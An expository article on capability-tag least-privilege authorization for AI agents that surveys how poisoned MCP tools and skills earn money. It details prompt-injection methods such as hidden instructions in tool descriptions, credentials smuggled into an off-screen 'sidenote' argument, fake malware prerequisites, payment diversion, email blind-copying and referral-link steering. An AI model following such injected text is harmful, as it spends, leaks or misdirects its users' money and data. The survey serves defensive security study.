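# Least-privilege authorization for AI agents by capability tag, and what it leaves a poisoned tool able to earn

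## Background: agents, tools and least privilege

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, often with a user's credentials. A tool is any function or service the agent can call, such as a web search, a database query or a bank transfer. Agents now rely on many tools that their users did not write. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of them built to take actions. Some tools serve an attacker, because their author built them that way or because someone altered them later.

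Least-privilege authorization by capability tag is one defence against poisoned tools. Each tool has capability tags, which are labels for the kinds of power it uses, such as "network" or "can make purchases". Each task gets a grant, which lists the tags it may use and any limits on them. An enforcement point, a component outside the model, checks every call when the agent makes it and refuses any that fall outside the grant. Most of these ideas are decades old, but they now apply to a new kind of program, the AI agent, whose behaviour depends on whatever text reaches it.

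### The tool-call loop

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes an agent as a model, a set of tools and a context. The context is the model's input text. It contains the developer's instructions, the list of available tools with their descriptions, the user's request, and every tool call so far with its result. At each step, the host (the program that runs the agent) feeds the whole context to the model, which outputs either a final answer or a proposed tool call. If the model proposes a call, the host executes it, appends the result to the context and runs the model again.

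The model produces text that names a tool and fills in the arguments, and the host makes the call with whatever passwords or keys it has stored, so the model never accesses a bank account directly. Surapani and colleagues point out that the person who asked, the model that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. The service receives a valid credential but usually no explanation of why the call was made.

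Take an invoice assistant at a small firm, with four tools:

| Tool | What it does | Power it uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `read_invoices` | Fetches invoices from the firm's accounts | Reads private data |
| `supplier_lookup` | Fetches a supplier's details from a third party's server | Uses the network |
| `send_email` | Writes to people outside the firm | Sends external messages |
| `pay_invoice` | Transfers money from the firm's account | Spends money |

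An attacker controls `supplier_lookup`. The other three tools are honest.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay what the firm owes a paper supplier. The host has already placed all four tool descriptions in the context. The model proposes a call to `read_invoices`, and the host logs in to the accounts and appends the invoice to the context. The model then proposes a call to `supplier_lookup` with the supplier's name, and the answer includes a bank account number. The model copies that number, which came from a stranger's server, into a call to `pay_invoice`, and the host sends the money to that account using the firm's own banking credentials.

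### MCP and skills

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is the common standard by which agents discover and call tools offered by servers. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a year later one marketplace listed more than 18,000 servers. The host runs one client for each server. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, description and input schema, which sets out the arguments the tool accepts. In the weather example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the tool is named `get_weather`, its description is a single line about getting current weather for a location, and its schema has one required argument, the location. When the model picks the tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with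 "New York" as the location, and the server's reply goes back to the model.

The Model Context Protocol architecture is designed to keep servers apart. The host keeps the full conversation, and each server should receive only the context it needs. This stops `supplier_lookup` from reading the firm's email directly, but text it returns can still end up in the same context as the description of `send_email`, where it can influence what the model does next.

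Human approval is the Model Context Protocol's main safeguard at the moment of a call, but the specification only recommends ("SHOULD") that a person be able to deny tool calls, so a host that approves everything automatically still complies. Approval can also be weak where it exists. Huang and colleagues found that the approval dialogs in two popular clients, Claude Desktop and Cline, included every argument, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values in full. Their demonstration attack put stolen credentials in an argument named `sidenote`, beyond the visible part of the dialog.

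A skill is an installable package of instructions that tells an agent how to do something. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines it as a folder containing a `SKILL.md` file and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. At startup the agent loads only each skill's name and description into its context, about 100 tokens per skill. It loads the full instructions when it activates the skill, and other files as it needs them. The format does not restrict what the instructions contain.

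This is why a skill can act outside MCP. Its instructions can include a terminal command, which the agent runs through the host's built-in shell, or point to a script in the folder. Neither route involves an MCP server, so a gate that inspects only MCP calls misses both. *From magic to malware* (Meller, 2026) makes this argument after tracing the most downloaded skill on one registry to password-stealing malware. The enforcement point therefore has to cover the shell and the file system as well as MCP.

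### Prompt injection and poisoned tools

Prompt injection covers any attack in which an attacker's text reaches the model's context and the model follows it as an instruction. Kim and colleagues trace the problem to the lack of separation between data and instructions. Ordinary computers can mark a region of memory as data that the processor must not run as code, but language models have no equivalent. Their next action depends on the entire context, and any part of it may sway the result. The attacker need not control a tool. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, lists web pages, documents and emails among the things that can carry the injected text. If a fraudster sends the firm an invoice with a hidden line addressed to AI assistants, `read_invoices` will deliver that line to the model even if nobody has tampered with the tool.

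A poisoned tool is a tool or skill whose description, output or code serves an attacker. Invariant Labs, a security company, coined the phrase "Tool Poisoning Attacks" in its *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025). Many researchers since, including Huang and colleagues, have applied it only to instructions hidden in a tool's metadata. This usage is too narrow for judging a permission system. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks and defences, also lists manipulated outputs and altered implementations, and the three forms cause harm in different places.

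A poisoned description takes effect earliest. *MCP-ITP* (2026) explains that the description enters the context when the host registers the tool, before the tool is called. The description of `supplier_lookup` might include a sentence telling the assistant to email a copy of every invoice to a "verification" address before paying. The model could then send the invoices with `send_email` without ever running `supplier_lookup`. Attackers can hide such sentences from human reviewers with zero-width characters, or place them in the schema's notes on individual arguments. Five of the seven clients that Huang and colleagues tested did not statically check this metadata.

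Sources disagree somewhat about how easy this is. *MCP-ITP* reports that injection texts written for tool results mostly fail when an attacker pastes them into tool descriptions. But texts written for descriptions can work well. Huang and colleagues cite MCPTox, a benchmark that ran 1,312 malicious test cases, built on 45 live servers, against 20 agents. The attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the attacker's action goes through, reached 72.8% against o1-mini, a now-old model.

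A poisoned output arrives when the tool returns a result. It may contain instructions, which makes it ordinary prompt injection delivered by the tool itself. It may instead contain only false information supplied by the attacker, which the agent acts on while doing what the user asked. Kim and colleagues call this data injection. In their example, a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, and the guide comes from an impostor. For the invoice assistant, the false information is a wrong account number. It would be hard to catch with a filter that searches for suspicious instructions, because it contains none.

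Poisoned code can do harm without influencing the model. Whoever runs the server behind `supplier_lookup` can keep every supplier name the assistant submits and build a list of the firm's business partners. The code may also have been harmless when the firm approved it. *MCP-DPT* describes the "rug pull", in which an attacker changes a tool's implementation or metadata after users trust it, without obviously changing its interface.

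For a permission-based defence, the attacks differ mainly in where the host can intervene. Poisoned descriptions and outputs usually do their damage through later calls to other tools, and the host can refuse those calls. The host cannot control code that runs on a third party's server, so it can only limit what it sends there.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles for protecting stored information. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege, and it shows designers where to put internal barriers. They compared the principle to the military's need-to-know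 rule.

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles matter just as much for capability tags. "Fail-safe defaults" means that a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. If the designer forgets a rule, a legitimate request fails and someone complains, whereas a forgotten prohibition in a permissive system lets an illegitimate request succeed, perhaps without anyone noticing. "Complete mediation" means that the system checks every access to every object, and Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

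Agents mostly ignore all this by default. Kim and colleagues observe that a typical agent runs as a single principal (the unit to which a system assigns permissions) with full access to every tool. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) expresses the result as a union of sets, which for the invoice assistant comes to:

authority = private data ∪ network ∪ external messages ∪ spending

Authority here means everything the agent can cause to happen, whether or not anyone intended it. The assistant has all of its authority even when the bookkeeper only wants a summary of last month's invoices, which requires only the first item. Adding a server expands the assistant's authority for every task. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog accordingly describes risk as "a property of the session, not of any single server" (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

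Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to the programs Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind. An engineer can work out in advance what a payroll program needs, because it does the same job every month. An agent forms its plan while it runs, partly in response to text that an attacker may have written.

### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits how much authority a program has. A separate problem is whose purposes that authority serves. The standard account of this problem is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

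Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file there, so the operators gave it permission to write to files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL, and one user gave that name for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the billing records were lost.

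The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, for an unrelated reason. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and the operators, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given write. He finds the obvious fixes inadequate. Refusing to write debugging output to SYSX might block users with a legitimate reason to put it there. Checking for the name BILL would leave other sensitive files in the directory unprotected. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two.

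The invoice assistant can be tricked in the same way. The attacker behind `supplier_lookup` has no access to the firm's bank account, but the assistant does, and the attacker's text can lead it to use that access. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, made the connection in April 2025, when he called language models "extremely vulnerable to confused deputy attacks". Surapani and colleagues go further and treat prompt injection more as a way around authorization than as a flaw in the model. In their view, each call should be checked for whether the right person authorized that specific action, which a valid credential does not prove.

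The agent's position is worse in one respect. Hardy's compiler received the user's file name as a separate argument, so a programmer could track where it came from. An agent's model processes the bookkeeper's request and the attacker's text in the same context, and nothing records which of them prompted a proposed call.

### Two meanings of "capability"

Hardy's own remedy was the capability, which here means something different from the "capability" in "capability tag". According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word in 1966, in a design for an operating system that runs many programs at once. In their design, each computation has a list of capabilities, each of which points to one object and states what the computation may do with it, such as read or write. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as "an unforgeable ticket", and holding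 it is enough to prove the right to use the object it names. In Hardy's version of the compiler, the operators give it a capability for the statistics file, and the user gives it one for the debugging output. The user has no capability for the billing file, so the user cannot give the compiler one.

The newer meaning is a label that names a kind of power. Anyone can write "can make purchases" in a tool's manifest, the file that declares its tags, but adding or omitting the tag changes the tool's access to a bank account only if an enforcement point acts on it. A page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation uses "capability" in two senses. It means a supported protocol feature in the "tools capability" that servers declare, but has its 1966 sense in a warning to developers that a handle "is a name, not a capability". A capability tag is always a label. The modern relative of the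 older idea is the capability token, a signed, short-lived credential that permits one kind of action on one resource.

The distinction matters in practice because the permission that failed at Tymshare was a broad category, which let a program write files in a particular directory. A grant that includes the spending tag is similarly broad. Omitting the tag can keep the assistant from calling `pay_invoice` while it summarizes invoices. When the task is to pay a supplier, however, the grant must include the tag, and the tag does not determine whose account receives the money.

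## How a poisoned tool makes money

Most of the poisoned skills researchers have found steal passwords and cryptocurrency. Stealing them takes a lot of access, so a host can prevent much of the theft by refusing that access. Other ways of making money need less access, and some need only the permissions an honest tool of the same kind would have.

The thefts on skill marketplaces also require a tag for running programs on the user's computer, a tag the invoice assistant did not need.

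### Stolen credentials and wallet keys

The best-documented cases come from ClawHub, the marketplace for skills that run on an open-source agent called OpenClaw. In early February 2026 Koi, a security company, audited all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. A typical ClawHavoc skill advertised something useful, such as a wallet tracker or a YouTube summarizer, but its documentation listed a "prerequisite" that was malware. The Mac version was Atomic Stealer, which takes saved passwords, browser data, chat sessions, login keys for remote servers and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Criminals rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month, so they presumably expect to steal more than that.

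Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* found malicious behavior in about 17% of the skills it analyzed in the same week. Of the malicious ones, 54% posed as cryptocurrency tools, which Bitdefender takes as a sign that attackers see wallets as the fastest way to make money. Some Solana skills rely on a file that stores the wallet's private key as plain text, so any program that can read the file can take over the wallet. One malicious skill posed as a backup utility and, without any separate malware, searched the agent's workspace for private keys and sent them to the attacker. Another 24% of the malicious skills posed as social media tools. Attackers can use a hijacked account to spread scams to people who trust its owner.

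Estimates of how common these skills are vary widely. Koi's first count put them at about 12% of the marketplace. Two weeks later, its update counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or about 8%. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from a snapshot of 98,380 skills and counted only the 157 whose malicious behavior it had confirmed, or about 0.2%.

These figures are a poor guide to the number of attackers, because most of the skills were near-copies. Bitdefender linked one account to 199 of them, and *Do Not Mention This to the User* attributes 54.1% of the observed activity to one actor. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub, found a fake prerequisite in 607 of them and concluded that the collection reflects a few large campaigns.

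Fake prerequisites expose a gap in any permission system for agents. If the agent installs the prerequisite, it has to run a command, which the host can refuse if the grant lacks the tag for running programs. But some of these skills included instructions for the user to paste the command into a terminal. The agent then makes no call, so the enforcement point has nothing to check.

ClawHub responded to the February reports by screening skills with two scanners, VirusTotal and ClawScan. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. It sorted them into three categories:

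- **Infostealers:** two skills posed as assistants for users of TradingView, a site for market charts, and delivered password-stealing malware for Macs.
- **Evasion:** one skill delivered Atomic Stealer and escaped detection by the scanners.
- **Agentic threats:** two skills, `letssendit` and `money-radar`, made money through what the agent itself did or recommended, without installing malware.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so its study shows that such skills got through the screening but not how often. The two agentic threats are the most relevant to capability tags because they made money from things users might well permit.

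### Market manipulation and diverted payments

The `letssendit` skill used agents' money to launch a cryptocurrency token called SENDIT. Its instructions led each agent to send SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, to a wallet the operator controlled. Once enough agents had joined, the operator bought SENDIT before passing any on to them. The token's price was set by a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy, so the operator paid the least.

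The token then went on public sale, where outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand. If those buyers pushed the price up, the operator could sell them the cheap tokens and start again with another wallet. Unit 42 calls this front-running, because the operator bought ahead of orders it knew were coming, and calls the whole scheme a pump-and-dump. Unit 42 does not report how much the operator made.

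The scheme depends on the spending tag. A host that grants the tag only to tasks that need it would keep `letssendit` from emptying a user's wallet during a request for a weather forecast. It would give less protection to a user who installed the skill to join token launches, since that user would probably grant the tag. Outside buyers, who have no say in what anyone's agent may do, would also bear some of the losses.

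Diverting a payment is simpler, and the attacker's tool does not have to spend anything. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on the data and tools that agents pick up as they run, write a tool call as:

Invoke(T, θ, C) → (o, Δ)

Here T is the tool, θ the arguments, C the context in which it runs (including the credentials), o the output and Δ the side effects, such as money leaving an account. An attacker can try to cause a call that the user never wanted, such as a payment during a task that only summarizes invoices. A grant without the spending tag would block that payment. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark, InjecAgent, in which agents made unauthorized transfers when there was no explicit permission check.

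The attacker can also wait for a payment that the user wants and change only θ, as `supplier_lookup` does when it supplies a false account number. An honest payment would need the same tags. The attacker earns the full amount of the invoice from a tool that has only the network tag, because `pay_invoice` makes the payment.

### Copied private data

In September 2025 Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The server, `postmark-mcp`, let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. According to Koi, fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the package developer's server. The developer had taken the code from Postmark's official repository and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Postmark's *Security Alert* confirmed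 that the company had no part in the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident.

The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi guessed that a fifth of these represented active use, or 300 organizations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gave an estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. This is only a rough guess, since one organization can download the same package many times. When Koi contacted the developer, he did not reply but removed the package from npm, which did not protect people who had already installed it. Nobody outside knows whether he sold or used the emails. They could have been valuable, because business email contains invoices and password resets, and a password reset can give its reader control of an account.

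A tool for sending email must have the tag for external messages, and adding the blind copy required no other tag. A check on the arguments of the agent's calls would also have missed the extra recipient, because the package's own code added it after the agent made the call.

A poisoned tool can also collect data that it has no permission to read. In June 2026, Microsoft described how this could happen in a hypothetical scenario that closely resembles the invoice assistant. A finance team builds an agent with access to the firm's list of approved vendors, its Outlook email and a third-party "invoice enrichment" server, which checks suppliers' bank details. The team approves the server for production without a separate security review.

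Later, a developer changes the enrichment tool's description but leaves its name and user-facing summary the same. The new description contains hidden instructions to retrieve the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to the lookup, supposedly to help detect fraud. Some hosts accept a changed description without asking for approval again. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent follows the instructions. The server returns a plausible answer and forwards the invoice summary to the attacker.

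Every action in this scenario is within the agent's normal permissions. The analyst has the right to read the invoices, and the firm has approved calls to the server. Microsoft concludes that firms should limit an agent's autonomy as well as its permissions, for example by requiring human approval for high-impact actions. It calls this "least agency". Its scenario stops at the theft, but a list of unpaid invoices would help someone send the firm convincing fake bills.

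*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found a real skill that collected data with even less effort. It offered stock analysis and sent every request through a server the attacker controlled. These requests could include portfolio identifiers and session tokens, the temporary credentials that keep a user logged in. A legitimate stock-analysis skill would need the same network tag to fetch prices.

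### Calls meant for another provider

A tool's provider can also earn money by getting the model to choose its tool over a competitor's. When the agent calls the tool, the provider may collect a usage fee or show an advertisement, and it receives whatever data the agent puts in the arguments.

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) showed that web pages and plugin descriptions written to appeal to models could greatly increase how often the models recommended them, and argued that economic incentives might make the practice widespread. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), Faghih, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used tools with edited descriptions more than ten times as often as the same tools with their original descriptions.

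*MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who publishes a paid MCP server and writes its name and description so that models prefer it to similar servers. Crude self-praise won every test call in most settings, but human reviewers could easily notice it, so the paper also develops advertising copy that looks less suspicious. The paper estimates that such attacks could bring in more than $200,000 a year at competitors' expense among web search servers alone. All three studies tested models that are now old.

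Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, tested more recent models and separated the features that mislead them. They connected each model to two MCP servers, one legitimate and one belonging to an attacker, and asked it to fetch a dataset and store it. The attacker controlled nothing except its own server. Its tool had either an unrelated name or the legitimate tool's name. Its description was unrelated, copied, or rewritten to claim some official approval. Its schema either accepted the arguments that the task required or did not. That makes twelve combinations, and each model faced each of them 50 times, in ten wordings of the request. These are the shares of trials in which the model called the attacker's tool in three of the combinations:

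| Attacker's tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same name and description, incompatible schema | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name and description, compatible schema | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 6% |
| Unrelated name, description claiming approval, compatible schema | 4% | 20% | 50% | 42% | 0% |

A familiar name alone did not mislead the models, but a complete copy nearly always misled three of the five. Half of the requests named the trusted destination or the intended provider, which made no difference to those three models when the copy was complete. Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user for clarification in the other 94% of trials. This prevents a silent mistake but leaves the user to tell apart two tools that look identical. The experiment covered only one task, so the rates could be quite different for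 other kinds of tool.

Anbiaee and colleagues call this failure provider misbinding. They treat it as separate from authorization, which governs what a tool may do rather than whose tool it is. Capability tags do not help the host choose between the two servers. Both tools fetch and store data, so an accurate manifest would give them the same tags.

### Referral commissions

The other agentic threat that Unit 42 found, `money-radar`, was presented as an adviser on overseas financial products. It compared brokerages, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and money transfer services for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before each use of the skill, the agent had to download a list of about 60 products from a domain that researchers had already linked to malicious campaigns. Each product came with a referral link, which lets a company see who sent a customer and pay that person a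 commission. The skill's instructions required the agent to use these links every time.

A user who asked where to open a brokerage account would therefore get the publisher's list presented as expert advice. By editing the list, the publisher could change partners or promote whatever paid best at any time, without changing the installed skill. Unit 42 contrasts this with ordinary affiliate fraud, where someone adds a referral code to a link the customer was going to click anyway, whereas this skill also generated the recommendation.

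This required very little access, only the ability to download a list and produce text. The skill did not need the user's files or the ability to spend money, because users would open the account and deposit the money themselves. The skill used a shell command for the download, but an ordinary web request would have worked. If the publisher had written fixed links into the skill's instructions, it would not have needed network access either.

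Many honest websites earn commissions, so earning one is not in itself an attack. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) measured how common paid content is among MCP servers. In November 2026 they found evidence of advertising on 579 of 101,363 open endpoints (0.57%) and in 52 of 122,656 software packages. These are lower bounds, since another 159,724 endpoints required a login. The servers' operators had inserted at least half of the ads themselves, mostly as affiliate links.

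The practice is still rare, but users have little chance of noticing it where it exists. Only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit "sponsored" label, and 64.9% of the ad links hid their destination. Even a labelled ad passes through the model, which may leave the label out of its answer. The ads also depended on what the user seemed to want. Repeating a query produced almost the same ads (a similarity of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1), but asking about the same subject with an intention to buy lowered the similarity by 0.40.

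To avoid causing harm, Pouryousef and colleagues called only tools whose own annotations or names suggested they were read-only. All the ads they collected from live servers therefore came from tools that appeared to change nothing. Most of these operators are probably just running a business, but a poisoned tool could earn commissions in the same way. An enforcement point that checks tags cannot distinguish a paid recommendation from an honest one, because in both cases the tool only returns text.

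### The tags each route needs

An attacker can use poisoned descriptions and outputs to exploit other tools' powers, so the table below separates the tags the attacker's own tool needs from those that other tools in the same task must have.

| Route to income | Tags on the poisoned tool | Tags on other tools in the task | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stealing credentials and wallet keys | Running programs, or reading private data and using the network. None if the user installs the malware by hand | None | ClawHavoc |
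| Manipulating a market | Spending money and using the network | None | `letssendit` |
| Diverting a payment | Using the network | Spending money | `supplier_lookup` |
| Copying private records | Using the network | Reading private data | Microsoft's scenario |
| Copying email | Sending external messages | None | `postmark-mcp` |
| Taking another provider's calls | The same tags as the honest tool | None | Provider misbinding |
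| Earning referral commissions | None if the links are fixed, or using the network if the publisher wants to change them | None | `money-radar` |

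## Capability tags: what a tool declares

Marketplaces, protocols and research systems each have their own list of capability tags, and the lists differ in what counts as a power. Some tags stand for parts of a computer, such as its file system, and others for consequences, such as a purchase. A host can deny a task permission to spend money only if some tag stands for spending, and several of the lists have no such tag.

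### ClawHub's tags and labels

In late February 2026, a few weeks after the first reports of ClawHavoc, a developer on the OpenClaw project proposed capability tags for ClawHub skills. *feat(capabilities): Initial capability manifest support (legacy + map)* (vincentkoc, 2026) defined seven tags: shell, filesystem, network, browser, sessions, messaging and scheduling. Skill authors would list them in the skill's `SKILL.md` file, and ClawHub would publish them through its API and pass them to its security evaluator. A companion proposal, *feat(capabilities): Skill capability badges and declaration visibility in UI* (vincentkoc, 2026), would show them as badges on the skill's page. Under both proposals, authors could still publish skills without tags.

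Both proposals were still open in early March, and the tags do not appear in later documentation. In July 2026, OpenClaw's *Skill format* let authors declare the command-line programs a skill needs, its configuration files and its environment variables (named values, often secret keys, that a program reads from the system). It had no field for capability tags. Its example, a skill for the task manager Todoist, declares the program `curl` and a variable named `TODOIST_API_KEY`. A reader can infer that the skill contacts Todoist with the user's key, but not whether it only reads tasks or also deletes them. At least one tutorial, *Build an OpenClaw Skill* from Use Apify, taught authors to write a `capabilities` block anyway. It withdrew that advice on September 9, 2026, because no such block exists in OpenClaw's documentation.

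ClawHub did adopt a different set of labels, shown on skill pages under "Capability signals". The page for Lee's *ClawMoney*, a skill that earns money by doing social media tasks, had four: "Crypto", "Requires wallet", "Can make purchases" and "Posts externally". According to a note below them, the labels describe the authority a skill may exercise and are separate from any verdict that it is malicious. Dhahri's *onchainclaw*, a skill for a social network of AI agents, also had "Can sign transactions" and "Requires sensitive credentials". Dhahri had declared no credentials, so ClawHub probably assigns these labels itself.

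The labels and the seven proposed tags each miss something the other covers. ClawMoney's instructions for the agent included force-quitting processes, installing software, deleting login data that unrelated apps might also use, and starting a background service that accepts jobs from other people's agents. None of its four labels covers running programs, but the proposed shell tag would have. The proposed tags, however, include nothing for wallets or purchases.

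ClawHub's labels do not restrict what a skill can do. The page for ClawHub's *clawchain browsing skills* had a warning about "sensitive or high-impact capabilities" and still showed the install command. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, as of November 2026 the capability signals contribute to a risk analysis. Each release gets a risk level for how much power it has and a separate audit status such as "Pass" or "Warn". A skill that publishes posts might have a medium risk level without being malicious. Users control what an agent can call through a separate OpenClaw setting, tool policy.

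### AgentBound's manifest

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, designed tags that do restrict what a tool can do. AgentBound is an access control system for MCP servers, modelled on Android's app permissions. To build its vocabulary, they took 16 uses of AI agents from 11 papers and matched each to Android permissions. They then compared the result with the permission system in macOS, since most MCP servers run on desktop computers. They dropped permissions specific to phones, merged some narrow ones and added entries for system functions such as environment variables. That left 18 entries:

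| Category | What the entries permit |
| --- | --- |
| Files | Reading, writing, deleting |
| System | Reading environment variables, setting them, running commands, managing processes |
| Network | Outgoing connections, incoming connections, Bluetooth |
| Peripherals | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
| Other | Location, notifications, reading the clipboard, writing to the clipboard |

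Each entry has a formal name, such as `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` for reading files. A server's manifest is a JSON file with a short description in English and a list of these entries. The entries are general: the one for reading files does not specify which files. AgentBound turns them into concrete permissions when the agent runs:

1. The developer lists the general entries in the manifest.
2. The agent requests a concrete permission under each entry. For files this is a directory and an access mode (read-only or read-write), and for outgoing connections it is an exact URL.
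3. The user approves or refuses each request in a dialog.
4. AgentBound starts the server in a sandbox with only the approved permissions. If the agent requests something that no manifest entry covers, AgentBound aborts the run.

Bühler and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes documentation for a program. One server can read the source code and write to the README file, and another can access a single documentation website. Without the limit to that website, the general network entry would also have let the second server connect to an attacker's site.

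Approving every permission on every run would be tedious, so a developer whose server always contacts the same address can write that address into the manifest, and the person building the agent can import it. Permissions that change from run to run, such as the working directory, need consent each time.

Bühler and colleagues sent generated manifests to 96 projects, and the developers who replied confirmed that the vocabulary covered everything their servers needed. This is good evidence that the vocabulary's 18 entries are enough to describe what a server does on the computer where it runs, but much weaker evidence that they describe what an agent can do through the server. For example, a server that makes bank transfers and one that checks the weather could both declare `mcp.ac.network.client`, the entry for outgoing connections.

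AgentBound also attaches the manifest to a server, which may offer several tools. If the firm's accounting server provided both `read_invoices` and `pay_invoice`, the two tools would share one set of entries, and a host could not use the manifest to permit one without the other.

### Model Context Protocol annotations

The Model Context Protocol has tags of its own, under the name "annotations", and these do belong to individual tools. A March 2025 revision of the specification introduced four optional true-or-false hints:

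| Hint | Meaning if true | Default if missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, and not only add them | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

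The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that are not read-only. The defaults are cautious, so a client should assume that a tool without annotations can change or destroy things and reach the outside world.

The server supplies the annotations for its own tools, so an attacker who controls the server can set them to anything. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It does not require a client to refuse a call, or even to ask the user, on the basis of an annotation. Bühler and colleagues point out that the specification makes the host responsible for enforcing policy and managing consent.

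Even an accurate hint can mislead a host that treats every read-only tool as safe. The `supplier_lookup` tool changes nothing, so setting `readOnlyHint` to true is correct, but every call sends data to the attacker. The enrichment tool in Microsoft's scenario could have had the same hint.

Payments are also hard to classify. A transfer adds an entry to the bank's records and deletes nothing, so a developer could argue in good faith that `pay_invoice` is not destructive. But the firm would probably consider a payment to the wrong account destructive.

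### Informing, searching and binding

A tag can help people decide whether to install a tool, help them find it, or limit what it can do at runtime. Problems arise when a host treats a tag meant for search as a permission.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses two vocabularies to prevent this in its proposed protocol, which lets agents from different organizations verify one another. System capabilities such as `fs.read` and `network.fetch` come from a closed list, and the system enforces them at runtime. Semantic tags such as `legal-review` and `financial-analysis` are open-ended descriptions of expertise that help a requester find a suitable agent but "carry no enforcement weight". If a host instead opened the firm's accounts to any agent tagged `financial-analysis`, an attacker could get in by adding the tag. The paper presents only a design and leaves performance tests to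 later papers.

ClawHub has also used tags for search. In April 2026, its *HTTP API* documentation listed a `capabilityTag` filter for plugins, which are packages that add integrations to OpenClaw. By June, OpenClaw's *HTTP API* listed a category filter instead.

| Vocabulary | Example | Who assigns the tag | Effect at runtime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClawHub's proposed tags | shell | The skill's author | None |
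| ClawHub's listing labels | "Can make purchases" | Probably ClawHub | None |
| AgentBound's entries | `mcp.ac.network.client` | The server's developer | The sandbox blocks whatever the manifest and the user have not allowed |
| MCP annotations | `readOnlyHint` | The server | Whatever the client chooses |
| InterSAGE's system capabilities | `network.fetch` | The developer sets a maximum, and others can only narrow it | The design calls for enforcement |
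| InterSAGE's semantic tags | `legal-review` | The agent that advertises itself | None |

Binding tags can also describe either the permissions a tool needs or what the tool lets the agent do. InterSAGE's tool manifests have a separate field for each. The `pay_invoice` tool needs a network connection and lets the agent spend the firm's money. AgentBound's entries describe what the tool's code needs, which is the information a sandbox requires. A task's grant has to cover what the tool lets the agent do, because an attacker who misleads the agent can misuse a legitimate payment tool without changing its code.

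### Coarse and fine tags

Coarse tags are easy to write and understand. A user installing a skill can consider seven tags, but probably not seventy. But each coarse tag covers a lot. The proposed ClawHub tag "filesystem" would apply to both a skill that reads one folder and a skill that deletes everything, while AgentBound has separate entries for reading, writing and deleting.

Apache Magpie, a framework of skills and tools for maintaining software projects, shows how a coarse vocabulary can fail. It had nine tags for both skills and tools, most of them named after stages of work such as "triage" and "review". The stages made sense for skills, which carry out work, but tools do not have stages. Apache Magpie's *RFC-AI-0005* reports that 24 of the 33 tools were tagged "setup", including an email connector, a sandbox and a program that removes personal information. Four of the nine tags applied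 to no tools.

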